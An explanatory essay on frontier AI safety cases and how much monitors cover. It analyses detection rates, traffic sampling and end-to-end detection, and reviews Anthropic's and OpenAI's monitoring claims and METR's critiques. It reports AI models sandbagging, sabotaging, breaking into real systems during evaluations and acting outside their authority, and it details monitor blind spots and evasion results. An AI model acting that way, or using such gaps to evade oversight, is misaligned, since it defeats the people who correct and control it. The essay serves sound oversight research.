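# What a frontier AI safety case can claim about the coverage of its monitors

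## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to say a monitor covers a failure?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. Since 2024, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to make similar arguments about their systems, often relying partly on monitors. A monitor is a model, classifier or rule that reads an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags some of them for a response. It is supposed to catch the AI system if it does something dangerous. How far a monitor supports a safety case depends on what "catch" and "cover" mean, and people use both words loosely.

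### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The paper sketches a case for an imaginary model, with the objective that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The conditions in the scope of this case include a monitor, an AI assistant that watches users' activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff.

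Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to maintain its code, and worries that the agent might delete other teams' data. One *claim* in its safety case could be that the monitor flags at least 85% of the sessions in which the agent does this. For *evidence*, staff write 200 transcripts that contain such a deletion and run the monitor on them. It flags 184, or 92%.

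An *argument* has to connect the evidence to the claim. Here, the argument is that the company runs the same monitor with the same settings in daily use as in the test, and that the staged deletions are similar enough to the ones the agent would really carry out. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt the claim or the step from evidence to claim. If the monitor missed two real deletions last month, that counts directly against the claim. If the staff wrote all 200 transcripts from one template, the 92% may be accurate but weak evidence about real sessions. The company can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or state that the doubt remains.

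People skip the argument step surprisingly often. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Skipping the argument is very tempting with monitors, because a test produces a percentage that is easy to mistake for a conclusion.

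The UK formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries followed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early framework for advanced AI, with four kinds of argument: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda the same year. In 2025, Anthropic published an argument of this type about its own deployed models, *Anthropic's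 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues).

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers base their safety cases mostly on tests run shortly before release, while engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from first design to decommissioning. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge an older complaint that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work.

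Monitors matter most for control arguments. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, notes that developers have so far relied mostly on inability arguments, which become harder to make as models improve. Once a model might be able to do serious damage, the developer has to show that something would stop it.

### What a monitor reads, and when

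Monitors can check hardware, input prompts, a model's internal computations or its outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The monitors that companies use on their own AI agents mostly read text, which can include the user's instructions, the agent's tool calls (its commands to other software) and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts).

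What a monitor can judge depends on what it can see. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors for internal use, both built on another of its models. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, while the other also reads the prompts. In the deletion example, a monitor that can't see the prompt may be unable to tell whether the user asked for the deletion.

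A blocking monitor checks an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of its test environment. If it detects an attempt, it stops the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Offline monitoring reviews actions afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors review transcripts of finished actions and human reviewers then examine whatever the monitors flagged.

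Blocking can stop a harmful action before it happens, but the monitor must decide quickly, and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Offline review can be slower and more careful, but by then the action has happened. IT Brief Australia reported that lower latency could eventually let OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents check actions in advance. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a plan for Google's internal agents that accepts delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions but calls for real-time blocking of particularly high-risk ones, such as major cyberattacks.

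### Detection rate and false alarms

A typical monitor scores each transcript for how suspicious it looks and flags those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags out of those it reads. A lower threshold also gives reviewers more harmless cases to check.

The second effect is large because harmful cases are rare. In an invented example, a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week, ten of them harmful. With a low threshold, the monitor flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the harmless transcripts. That makes about 1,009 flags, of which fewer than one in a hundred are harmful transcripts. With a stricter threshold, it flags seven of the ten and 0.1% of the rest, which makes about 107 flags, roughly one in fifteen of them harmful. Reviewers can manage that many, but the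 monitor misses two more harmful transcripts. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so the company needs a better monitor to reduce both.

Real figures are of a similar order. The Anthropic monitor that reads prompts flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. An earlier version, which did not write out its reasoning before deciding, flagged 0.3% and caught fewer staged cases on most of the test sets. The extra detection came from changing the monitor rather than the threshold, but it still brought more flags. No team could read them all, so a second stage discards 95% of the flags, and a summarising tool then gives a researcher around 30 transcript summaries a week.

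A detection rate quoted without a false alarm rate therefore means very little. A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

When someone says that a monitor covers an AI system, they may mean any of the following:

- **Traffic coverage:** the share of the system's activity that the monitor reads.
- **Detection rate:** the share of the harmful cases it reads that it flags.
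- **Range:** the failure classes for which that detection rate holds. A failure class is a group of failures alike enough that one can expect a monitor to treat them alike.

Shah and Flynn distinguish the first two, using "coverage" for the fraction of traffic monitored and "recall" for the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught. Not everyone makes this distinction, and usage isn't settled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described the common terminology for monitoring deployed AI as still nascent.

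"Our monitor covers 99% of agent activity" may be true of the share of activity the monitor reads, but a reader could take it to mean that the monitor catches 99% of dangerous acts. A monitor that reads 99% of activity could flag half of the harmful acts, or none of them.

A detection rate can also seem to cover more kinds of failure than it does. Suppose a test stages 90 unauthorised deletions and ten cases of subtle research sabotage, and the monitor flags 88 of the deletions and two of the sabotage cases. It catches 90% of the failures in the test but only 20% of the sabotage. If the testers had left sabotage out, the overall rate would have risen to about 98%, and there would be no figure for sabotage. The range of failures considered also limits what the whole safety case can conclude. Schulz sketches a case against one danger, a model copying itself off the company's servers, and warns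 that ruling out one dangerous action does not make a complete safety case. A complete case also needs a separate argument for every other route to catastrophe.

People can also confuse a safeguard's range with the traffic it runs on. If a company truthfully says that it has a safeguard against a kind of harm, listeners may assume that the safeguard runs on all traffic. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons misuse in May 2025 but did not run them on one stream of traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

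### From the harmful act to the reviewer

Suppose a company has avoided all of these confusions and has a sound detection rate for a well-defined failure class. It still doesn't know how often its staff would find out about such a failure. For that, the monitor must read the harmful case and flag it, later filters must keep the flag, and a human reviewer must recognise the case for what it is. The share of all harmful cases that get through every step is the end-to-end detection rate:

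P(caught) = P(read) × P(flagged | read) × P(kept | flagged) × P(recognised | kept)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the third term is the chance that the filters keep a harmful case given that the monitor has read and flagged it.

In an example with invented figures, there are 1,000 harmful cases. The monitor reads 85% of them (850) and flags 90% of those (765). The filters pass 80% of the flagged cases to a reviewer (612), who recognises 90% of them (about 551). The company can truthfully say that its monitor "catches 90%", but its staff never learn of about 45% of the harmful cases. Even if the monitor flagged every harmful case it read, losses at the other steps would mean that staff learned of only about 61%.

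The multiplication is exact only if each figure describes the harmful cases that remain after the earlier steps. Multiplying rates from separate tests treats the steps as independent, which is a strong assumption. The first term, P(read), needs the most care because it is the share of *harmful* cases that the monitor reads. Traffic coverage can stand in for it only when harmful acts are no more common in unread traffic than in the rest. Anthropic made a judgement of this kind when it wrote that its missing coverage probably resembles a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall.

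Evidence about the later steps is weaker than evidence about flagging. In what it called a simple evaluation, Anthropic added five staged transcripts to a day's ordinary traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. That is encouraging for a filter that discards 95% of what it receives, but five cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Human review can also fail. In its review of training environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for too long. GovAI recommends that companies publish the fraction of staged attacks that reach human review and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.

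A harmful case can pass all four steps and still be recognized too late. A day's delay does little harm if the agent deletes data that the company has backed up, but if the agent sends the data to the open internet, learning about it the next day may be useless. A safety case that relies on detection to prevent or reverse harm therefore needs a fifth term, the chance that recognition comes in time. If that chance were 0.7 in the worked example, 55% of harmful cases would still be caught, but only about 39% would be caught in time.

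Detecting a failure can take months. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had the transcripts and began reviewing them on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

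## What do AI companies claim about their monitors, and what do outside reviewers say?

Anthropic has made claims about its monitors in a series of risk reports since October 2025, so readers can follow how the wording and evidence changed. OpenAI has described the monitor it runs on its internal coding agents and offers a different kind of evidence for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews companies' risk assessments, has examined parts of both companies' monitoring systems. It broadly agrees with Anthropic that the current risk is low but doubts several of the company's reasons.

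### Anthropic's claims up to April 2026

In the pilot report of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues assessed the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models (actions their developers did not intend) would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. It removed some text from the public version but showed METR the full text (Anthropic, 2025).

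In its review, METR (2025) wrote that the conclusions about the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident". Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in question, could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely and did not expect it to lead to significant sabotage, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Most monitors read text, and a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning has less evidence to work with if the model can settle on a harmful action without writing out the decision.

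Anthropic published another report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and reviewed two successive versions. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

Claims about monitors became much more specific in April 2026 with Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic split the risk into how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

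Anthropic said its best guess was that its monitors' detection rate on individual transcripts was "high against most kinds" of risk from a misaligned coding agent, except strategic sandbagging. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as when a model intentionally does poor safety research. Anthropic also guessed that Mythos Preview could not reliably exploit the monitoring's weaknesses, and that a model willing to attack once would probably attack several times. It concluded that offline monitoring "would likely produce evidence of egregious activities" in internal agent use.

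That conclusion covers only egregious acts, and producing evidence of an act is weaker than preventing it. Anthropic excludes sandbagging and threats that don't require malicious code, and it treats monitoring as a significant layer of defence only against threats it can recover from. A safety case could use the conclusion for a model that plants a code flaw that staff can later repair, but not for a model that quietly does bad safety research, which is the first of the six routes to harm on Anthropic's list.

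Sandbagging is hard to catch because the transcript can look as if the model tried and failed. Anthropic had encountered this problem earlier, when it tested an automated auditing tool (software that questions and probes a model before release). Researchers instructed ten models to behave in odd ways, and the tool identified seven of them. One of the three it missed was passively sandbagging on research, which the auditors could confuse with a lack of ability.

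Anthropic also cautioned that its safeguards depend significantly on secrecy, so they would work less well against a model that someone had deliberately trained on instructions for getting around them.

### What the April tests found

Anthropic tested its two offline monitors separately. The results below are for the versions in use in April 2026.

| Monitor | Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
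| Reads only what the agent writes | Deliberately misaligned models | 3 of 3 |
| | Staged sabotage conversations, chosen for stealth | 96% |
| | Staged sabotage conversations, with direct talk of the hidden goal removed | 97% |
| | Synthetic single completions | 72% |
| | Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |
| Also reads the prompts | Transcripts from an internal red-team exercise | 5 of 5 |
| | Real internal transcripts with reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 |
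| | Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| | Staged sabotage attempts, with the agent reasoning at length | 97% |
| | Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The 3 of 3 result is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic had trained those models to undermine the company but had not explicitly trained them to hide it. The staged sabotage conversations are a harder test. Anthropic selected stealthy examples from SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent does ordinary work while secretly attempting something harmful. The detection rate did not fall when testers removed direct discussion of the hidden goal from the agent's reasoning, so the monitor was evidently detecting more than open statements of a plan.

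The 72% comes from single stretches of model output (completions) rather than whole conversations. To produce them, Anthropic took a model without the usual refusals and prompted it to play a misaligned character reasoning about high-stakes work such as infrastructure and alignment research. In some of the completions the monitor missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. These are less alarming than harmful acts, though Anthropic wrote that some were clear enough that it would like to catch them. The monitor would also have more chances to flag something in a whole conversation. For both reasons, 72% may understate how often the monitor would flag a completed act of sabotage, but it's unclear by how much.

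The seven real transcripts deserve attention despite their small number because they are the only harmful transcripts in the table that nobody staged. They record Anthropic's own agents behaving recklessly or creating security risks, and staff often learned of such cases from sources other than this monitor. The current monitor flagged five and missed two. The older version flagged six, even though it did worse on most of the other tests, but with so few cases the difference may be chance.

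Anthropic also let a METR staff member attack the monitoring for three weeks. About a quarter of the medium-effort strategies got past the current monitor, and the best one reduced the detection rate to roughly zero. Anthropic reported that it had since patched some of the new vulnerabilities, and that none was as severe as those it already knew about.

The same monitor therefore has a detection rate of 100% on one test and about 0% on another, and averaging the two would be meaningless. Anthropic judged the true rate "likely high", but said it could be very low if the model knew certain strategies. The claim about the monitor thus depends on Mythos Preview not knowing these strategies, or not being able to use them well. As evidence, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview and earlier models did not name the weaknesses when staff asked them to guess the most important ones. A model that was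 hiding its knowledge would give the same answers, so Anthropic also needs its separate argument that the model is bad at keeping secrets. If a later model is better at keeping secrets, the claim about the monitor will be weaker, even if its test scores don't change.

In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only under conditions that its pre-release audit did not reproduce. The audit did not flag the model, but monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. A good reason to monitor everyday use is that it can catch behaviour that testers failed to provoke.

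### The parts that Anthropic did not test

There is much less evidence about how well the monitors work after the first flag. The second-stage filter kept four of five staged transcripts, but that trial covered only the monitor that reads prompts. Anthropic ran no similar test on the other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on detection.

The whole pipeline has a mixed record on real incidents. It surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during its deployment, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and although the monitor flagged both incidents, the second stage did not pass them on. Anthropic thought this was probably because the second stage concentrates on the high-risk routes to harm. That focus may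 be sensible, since researchers read only about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) a week, but it means that staff learn about fewer accidents of this sort than the monitor's detection rate suggests.

Anthropic did not run adversarial transcripts through the pipeline end to end or evaluate the investigations that follow when a reviewer spots something. It expected those investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but wrote that they may not reliably catch subtler forms where the evidence is ambiguous.

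The monitors are also Claude models, and a misaligned monitor might overlook bad behaviour by a related model. Anthropic ran a few small tests that gave a model acting as monitor a reason to ignore misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. It cautioned that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

### The argument in the August 2026 report

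In its next assessment, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. The assessment also covered an unreleased internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more formal structure than its predecessors, with eight numbered claims about misalignment. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Pervasive misalignment would run through a model's behaviour in general, whereas context-dependent misalignment appears only in some situations. Other claims concern what would happen if a misaligned model did try to cause a catastrophe. Their wording varies with the threat:

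| Source of catastrophic harm | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Known or context-dependent misalignment, internal use, reversible threats | "likely to be mitigated" |
| Known or context-dependent misalignment, diffuse sandbagging | "likely to be mitigated" |
| Known or context-dependent misalignment, internal use, irreversible threats | "likely to be mitigated" |
| Known or context-dependent misalignment, external use | "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
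| Unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |

Monitoring matters most in the first row. The argument there has four steps:

1. A model inclined to do something harmful would try it repeatedly.
2. Some of those attempts would happen where a monitor reads them.
3. The monitor and the reviewers would detect at least one.
4. Staff would then limit the harm, for example by reversing the damage and looking for similar cases.

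This is a sensible way to use an imperfect monitor, because the company doesn't need to catch every attempt, or even most of them, if catching one is enough to start an investigation. A detection rate of 70% could be adequate for an agent that misbehaves repeatedly and doesn't plan to conceal it.

The argument is weaker when the attempts share a feature that also hides them. Repeated attempts are no easier to catch if they all happen where no monitor is running. Something close to this happened in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, all during cybersecurity evaluations. At the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged that its containment and monitoring work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", where it had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had stated in April that offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so the incidents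 don't strictly contradict its earlier claims about the monitors, but they do show how much the argument depends on step two.

The fourth step fails if the harm is complete before anyone reads the flag. For this reason, Anthropic deals with irreversible threats under a separate claim. It also has a separate claim for diffuse sandbagging, which it excluded from its April conclusion about monitoring. "Likely to be mitigated" in those rows should not be read as how often a monitor flags such behaviour.

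Unknown pervasive misalignment is the hardest case, because a model with consistent hidden goals could choose when to act and avoid repeating itself. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in this case, and gives the claim no more than about a page. Most of its argument about this most dangerous kind of model is that it probably doesn't have one. It gives roughly nine pages to the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities and twelve to the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

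According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's report, people were still reviewing about 50 trajectories a week, and about half of the text from the main agent tools reached the monitor that reads prompts. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had found that it accidentally trained on a model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. A monitor that scores well on staged transcripts with frank reasoning may do worse on a model that has learned to hide its thinking. Anthropic has since added technical measures to make such accidents less likely.

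### OpenAI's evidence, and Google's

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. When OpenAI described the system, the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. OpenAI said that more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

The published results mostly record what the monitor found. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that it processed tens of millions of coding trajectories over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

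Five months without an alert at the highest level could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor cannot recognise scheming. To tell which, OpenAI would need to know how often the monitor gives its highest rating to staged cases that deserve it.

OpenAI's most direct evidence about what its monitor misses is that it flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others they had not reported. This check is useful because the failures were real and employees found them without the monitor. If their reports were a random sample of all failures, catching every one would suggest a very high detection rate.

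The incidents that employees report are unlikely to be a random sample, because people report what they notice. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, 40 conspicuous and 60 subtle. The monitor flags all 40 conspicuous ones and 15 of the subtle ones. Employees report ten incidents, all conspicuous. The company can truthfully say that its monitor flagged everything employees reported and found 45 further incidents, even though the monitor missed 45 of the 100. This problem is worst for sabotage that a model tries to hide.

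OpenAI has also let outsiders examine the system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work, starting on July 21, 2026, by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The two reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They concentrated on what share of agent activity OpenAI monitors and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. They focused less on how often the monitor flags the harmful transcripts it reads.

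METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. METR estimated that monitoring reached roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this. The findings apply to the system as of July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

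For Google DeepMind, the nearest counterpart is Shah and Flynn's plan for Google's internal agents, though as a plan it is not evidence of how well the monitors work. Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered the risk of rogue deployments, in which a company's internal AI agents run outside its control. METR stated that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

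### METR's review of the August report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assessed Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

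The reviewers were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism even from reviewers who agree with the conclusion, because a safety case should support different conclusions for safe and unsafe systems. If Anthropic could have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report should do little to change a reader's view of the risk.

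METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary, because limited capabilities support a low rating only while they stay limited, and Anthropic itself expects more capable models. Once models are too capable for that reason to hold, the argument will have to rest on alignment training and safeguards, including monitors. A year earlier, METR had accepted the pilot report's conclusion partly for the same reason, and had already thought the claims about monitoring might be overconfident.

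Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Anthropic has reasonable grounds for withholding such material. It said in its April report that it redacts text that could increase misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, and that it left out details of the monitors' weaknesses to keep them out of future models' training data. But a company that publishes its monitors' successes and redacts their worst failures gives outsiders too favourable a picture, even if it doesn't mean to. Readers should probably adjust the public figures downwards.

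METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, and none to its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators, but METR had begun the review under the earlier terms.

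### What an outsider can work out

GovAI studied offline monitoring and concluded that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of these systems from what companies publish. Anthropic's unusually detailed April figures illustrate why.

To estimate the end-to-end detection rate, an outsider needs a figure for every step, from the monitor reading the activity to a reviewer recognizing the harm. Anthropic published many rates for the flagging step alone, and the estimate depends heavily on which one is used. The monitor flagged 5 of the 7 real incidents, or about 71%. If the second stage keeps 80% of flagged cases, as it did in the trial with five transcripts, about 57% reach a person. Using the 97% flagging rate from the staged sabotage attempts raises that to about 78%, while using the rate for METR's best attack lowers it to close to zero. These estimates don't account for activity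 the monitor never reads or harmful transcripts that reviewers see but dismiss.

Publishing more would narrow the range, but companies can publish only what they have measured. Anthropic could not have released an end-to-end detection rate for adversarial transcripts in April, because it had not measured one.

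## How much of what the AI does reaches the monitor?

To calculate traffic coverage, a company divides the amount of AI activity the monitor read by the total amount. The total is hard to measure because the company needs a complete list of the places where its AI runs, which may include employees' coding tools, automated research jobs, training environments, safety tests, and the systems of contractors and outside evaluators.

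If a company overlooks a system where its AI runs, that system's activity is missing from both the count of monitored transcripts and the total. Suppose a company logs 10 million transcripts a month and its monitor reads 9.5 million, so the company reports 95% coverage. If an unlisted test system produces another 5 million transcripts a month, the true coverage is about 63%. Staff could miss this error even if they studied the monitor's records closely, because those records contain nothing from the unlisted system.

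### The unit changes the percentage

Even with a complete list, the company has to decide what to count. Suppose its agents complete 1,000 sessions. In 900 of them the agent takes ten actions, and in the other 100 it works overnight and takes 1,000. If the monitor reads all of the short sessions and none of the long ones, it covers 90% of sessions but only about 8% of actions. If one kind of agent runs all the short sessions and another runs all the long ones, the monitor covers half of the kinds of agent.

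Companies also measure coverage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and this can give a very different figure from counting calls. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, the monitor that reads prompts samples 25% of the relevant calls to the model from the main coding tools, yet roughly half of the tokens from agent tools reach it at some point. The likely explanation is that each new call an agent makes usually includes the conversation so far. A monitor that reads one late call therefore also reads most of what came before it.

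For example, suppose a session has ten equally long steps, each with its own call, and the monitor has a 25% chance of reading each call. The monitor reads at least part of 94% of such sessions, and on average it reads about 72% of the steps. But it reads the last step only 25% of the time, because no later call repeats it. A company could truthfully report any of these figures, but if the agent does its damage in the last step, the relevant figure is 25%.

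For a safety case, the best unit for measuring coverage is usually the one in which the harm would occur. That might be a single action for deleting data, or a whole session for sabotage that a reader could recognise only by seeing many steps together.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's August report gives unusually detailed rates for its two offline monitors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a condensed version of the company's description. In the table, "extended thinking" means the model's written reasoning.

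| What the monitor reads | Traffic | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's output | Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent tools | All |
| Only the model's output | Output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompts and output | Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Prompts and output | Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
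| Prompts and output | All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also checks everything that the other monitor flags.

"All" in the first row applies only to most internal users, the most common tools, and output with extended thinking. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic. The report covers events up to July 15, so the rates predate the wider monitoring that Anthropic announced at the end of August.

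Combining these rates into one percentage would require knowing how much traffic falls in each row. For OpenAI, the one overall figure is METR's estimate that 75% to 94% of eligible agent traffic reaches the monitor.

A safety case should not rely on the claim on ai.rud.is that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. The same post gives tests of the model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as the main reason for the higher rating. But AISI ran those tests itself in late July, and the 0.2% rate applies to Anthropic's internal traffic. The claim might instead refer to the incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations, but Anthropic had said in April that offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so the rate there may have been zero.

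### What a 0.2% sample can find

Suppose a monitor reads a random 0.2% of some kind of traffic, and that traffic contains 100 harmful transcripts. The chance that the monitor skips any one of them is 0.998, so the chance that it skips all 100 is 0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance that it reads even one. In general, for a sampling rate *s* and *n* harmful transcripts:

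P(at least one read) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of harmful transcripts needed for the monitor to be likely to read at least one.

| Sampling rate | Chance of reading at least one of 100 | Harmful transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Nearly 100% | 11 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 2% | About 15,000 |

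A 5% sample therefore gives fairly good coverage of an agent that misbehaves often. At 0.2%, an agent could act harmfully a thousand times and still have a better than one in ten chance that the monitor never read any of it. Some of the traffic in Anthropic's 0.2% category may be sampled at a higher rate, because the output-only monitor reads 5% of output with extended thinking and tool use, and the two categories probably overlap.

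The monitor also has to flag the harmful transcripts it reads. If it flags 90% of them, the 18% drops to about 16.5%. A bigger problem is that the formula only works if the company picks each transcript separately. If all 100 harmful transcripts come from one long agent run, and the company samples whole runs, the chance of reading any of them is 0.2%.

A sample this small is still useful for finding common problems. If agents behaved badly in 1% of a million transcripts, the monitor would read about 20 of the 10,000 bad ones, and staff would have a good chance of discovering the problem. But the sample can't support a claim about rare, severe acts, which matter most in a safety case about catastrophe.

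### Places missing from the list

Anthropic has disclosed several failures where the problem was that nobody fully knew where its models were running or which safeguards applied there. It deserves some credit for publishing them, since other companies may well have similar gaps that they haven't found or reported.

The clearest example is the search behind Anthropic's July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later explained that it had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly.

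The search missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and one of the evaluations contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026. The earliest known incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, not the three months the first disclosure suggested.

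In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked the company what time period, models and types of evaluation the original runs covered, and whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These are the right questions to ask about any coverage figure. Knowing that the company searched 141,000 transcripts isn't enough to tell whether it searched the right ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. The larger set included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the staff who test models for dangerous abilities), as well as transcripts from training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which a Claude model then reviewed.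 It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search is much better evidence than the first because it depends far less on guesses about which tests could reach the internet. But it looked for only one kind of failure, and it covered many non-cybersecurity evaluations, not all of them. Its conclusion is also limited to serious cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions on real websites that Anthropic considers significantly less severe, including a model submitting a sensitive form when it should not have. These actions therefore don't contradict the earlier finding.

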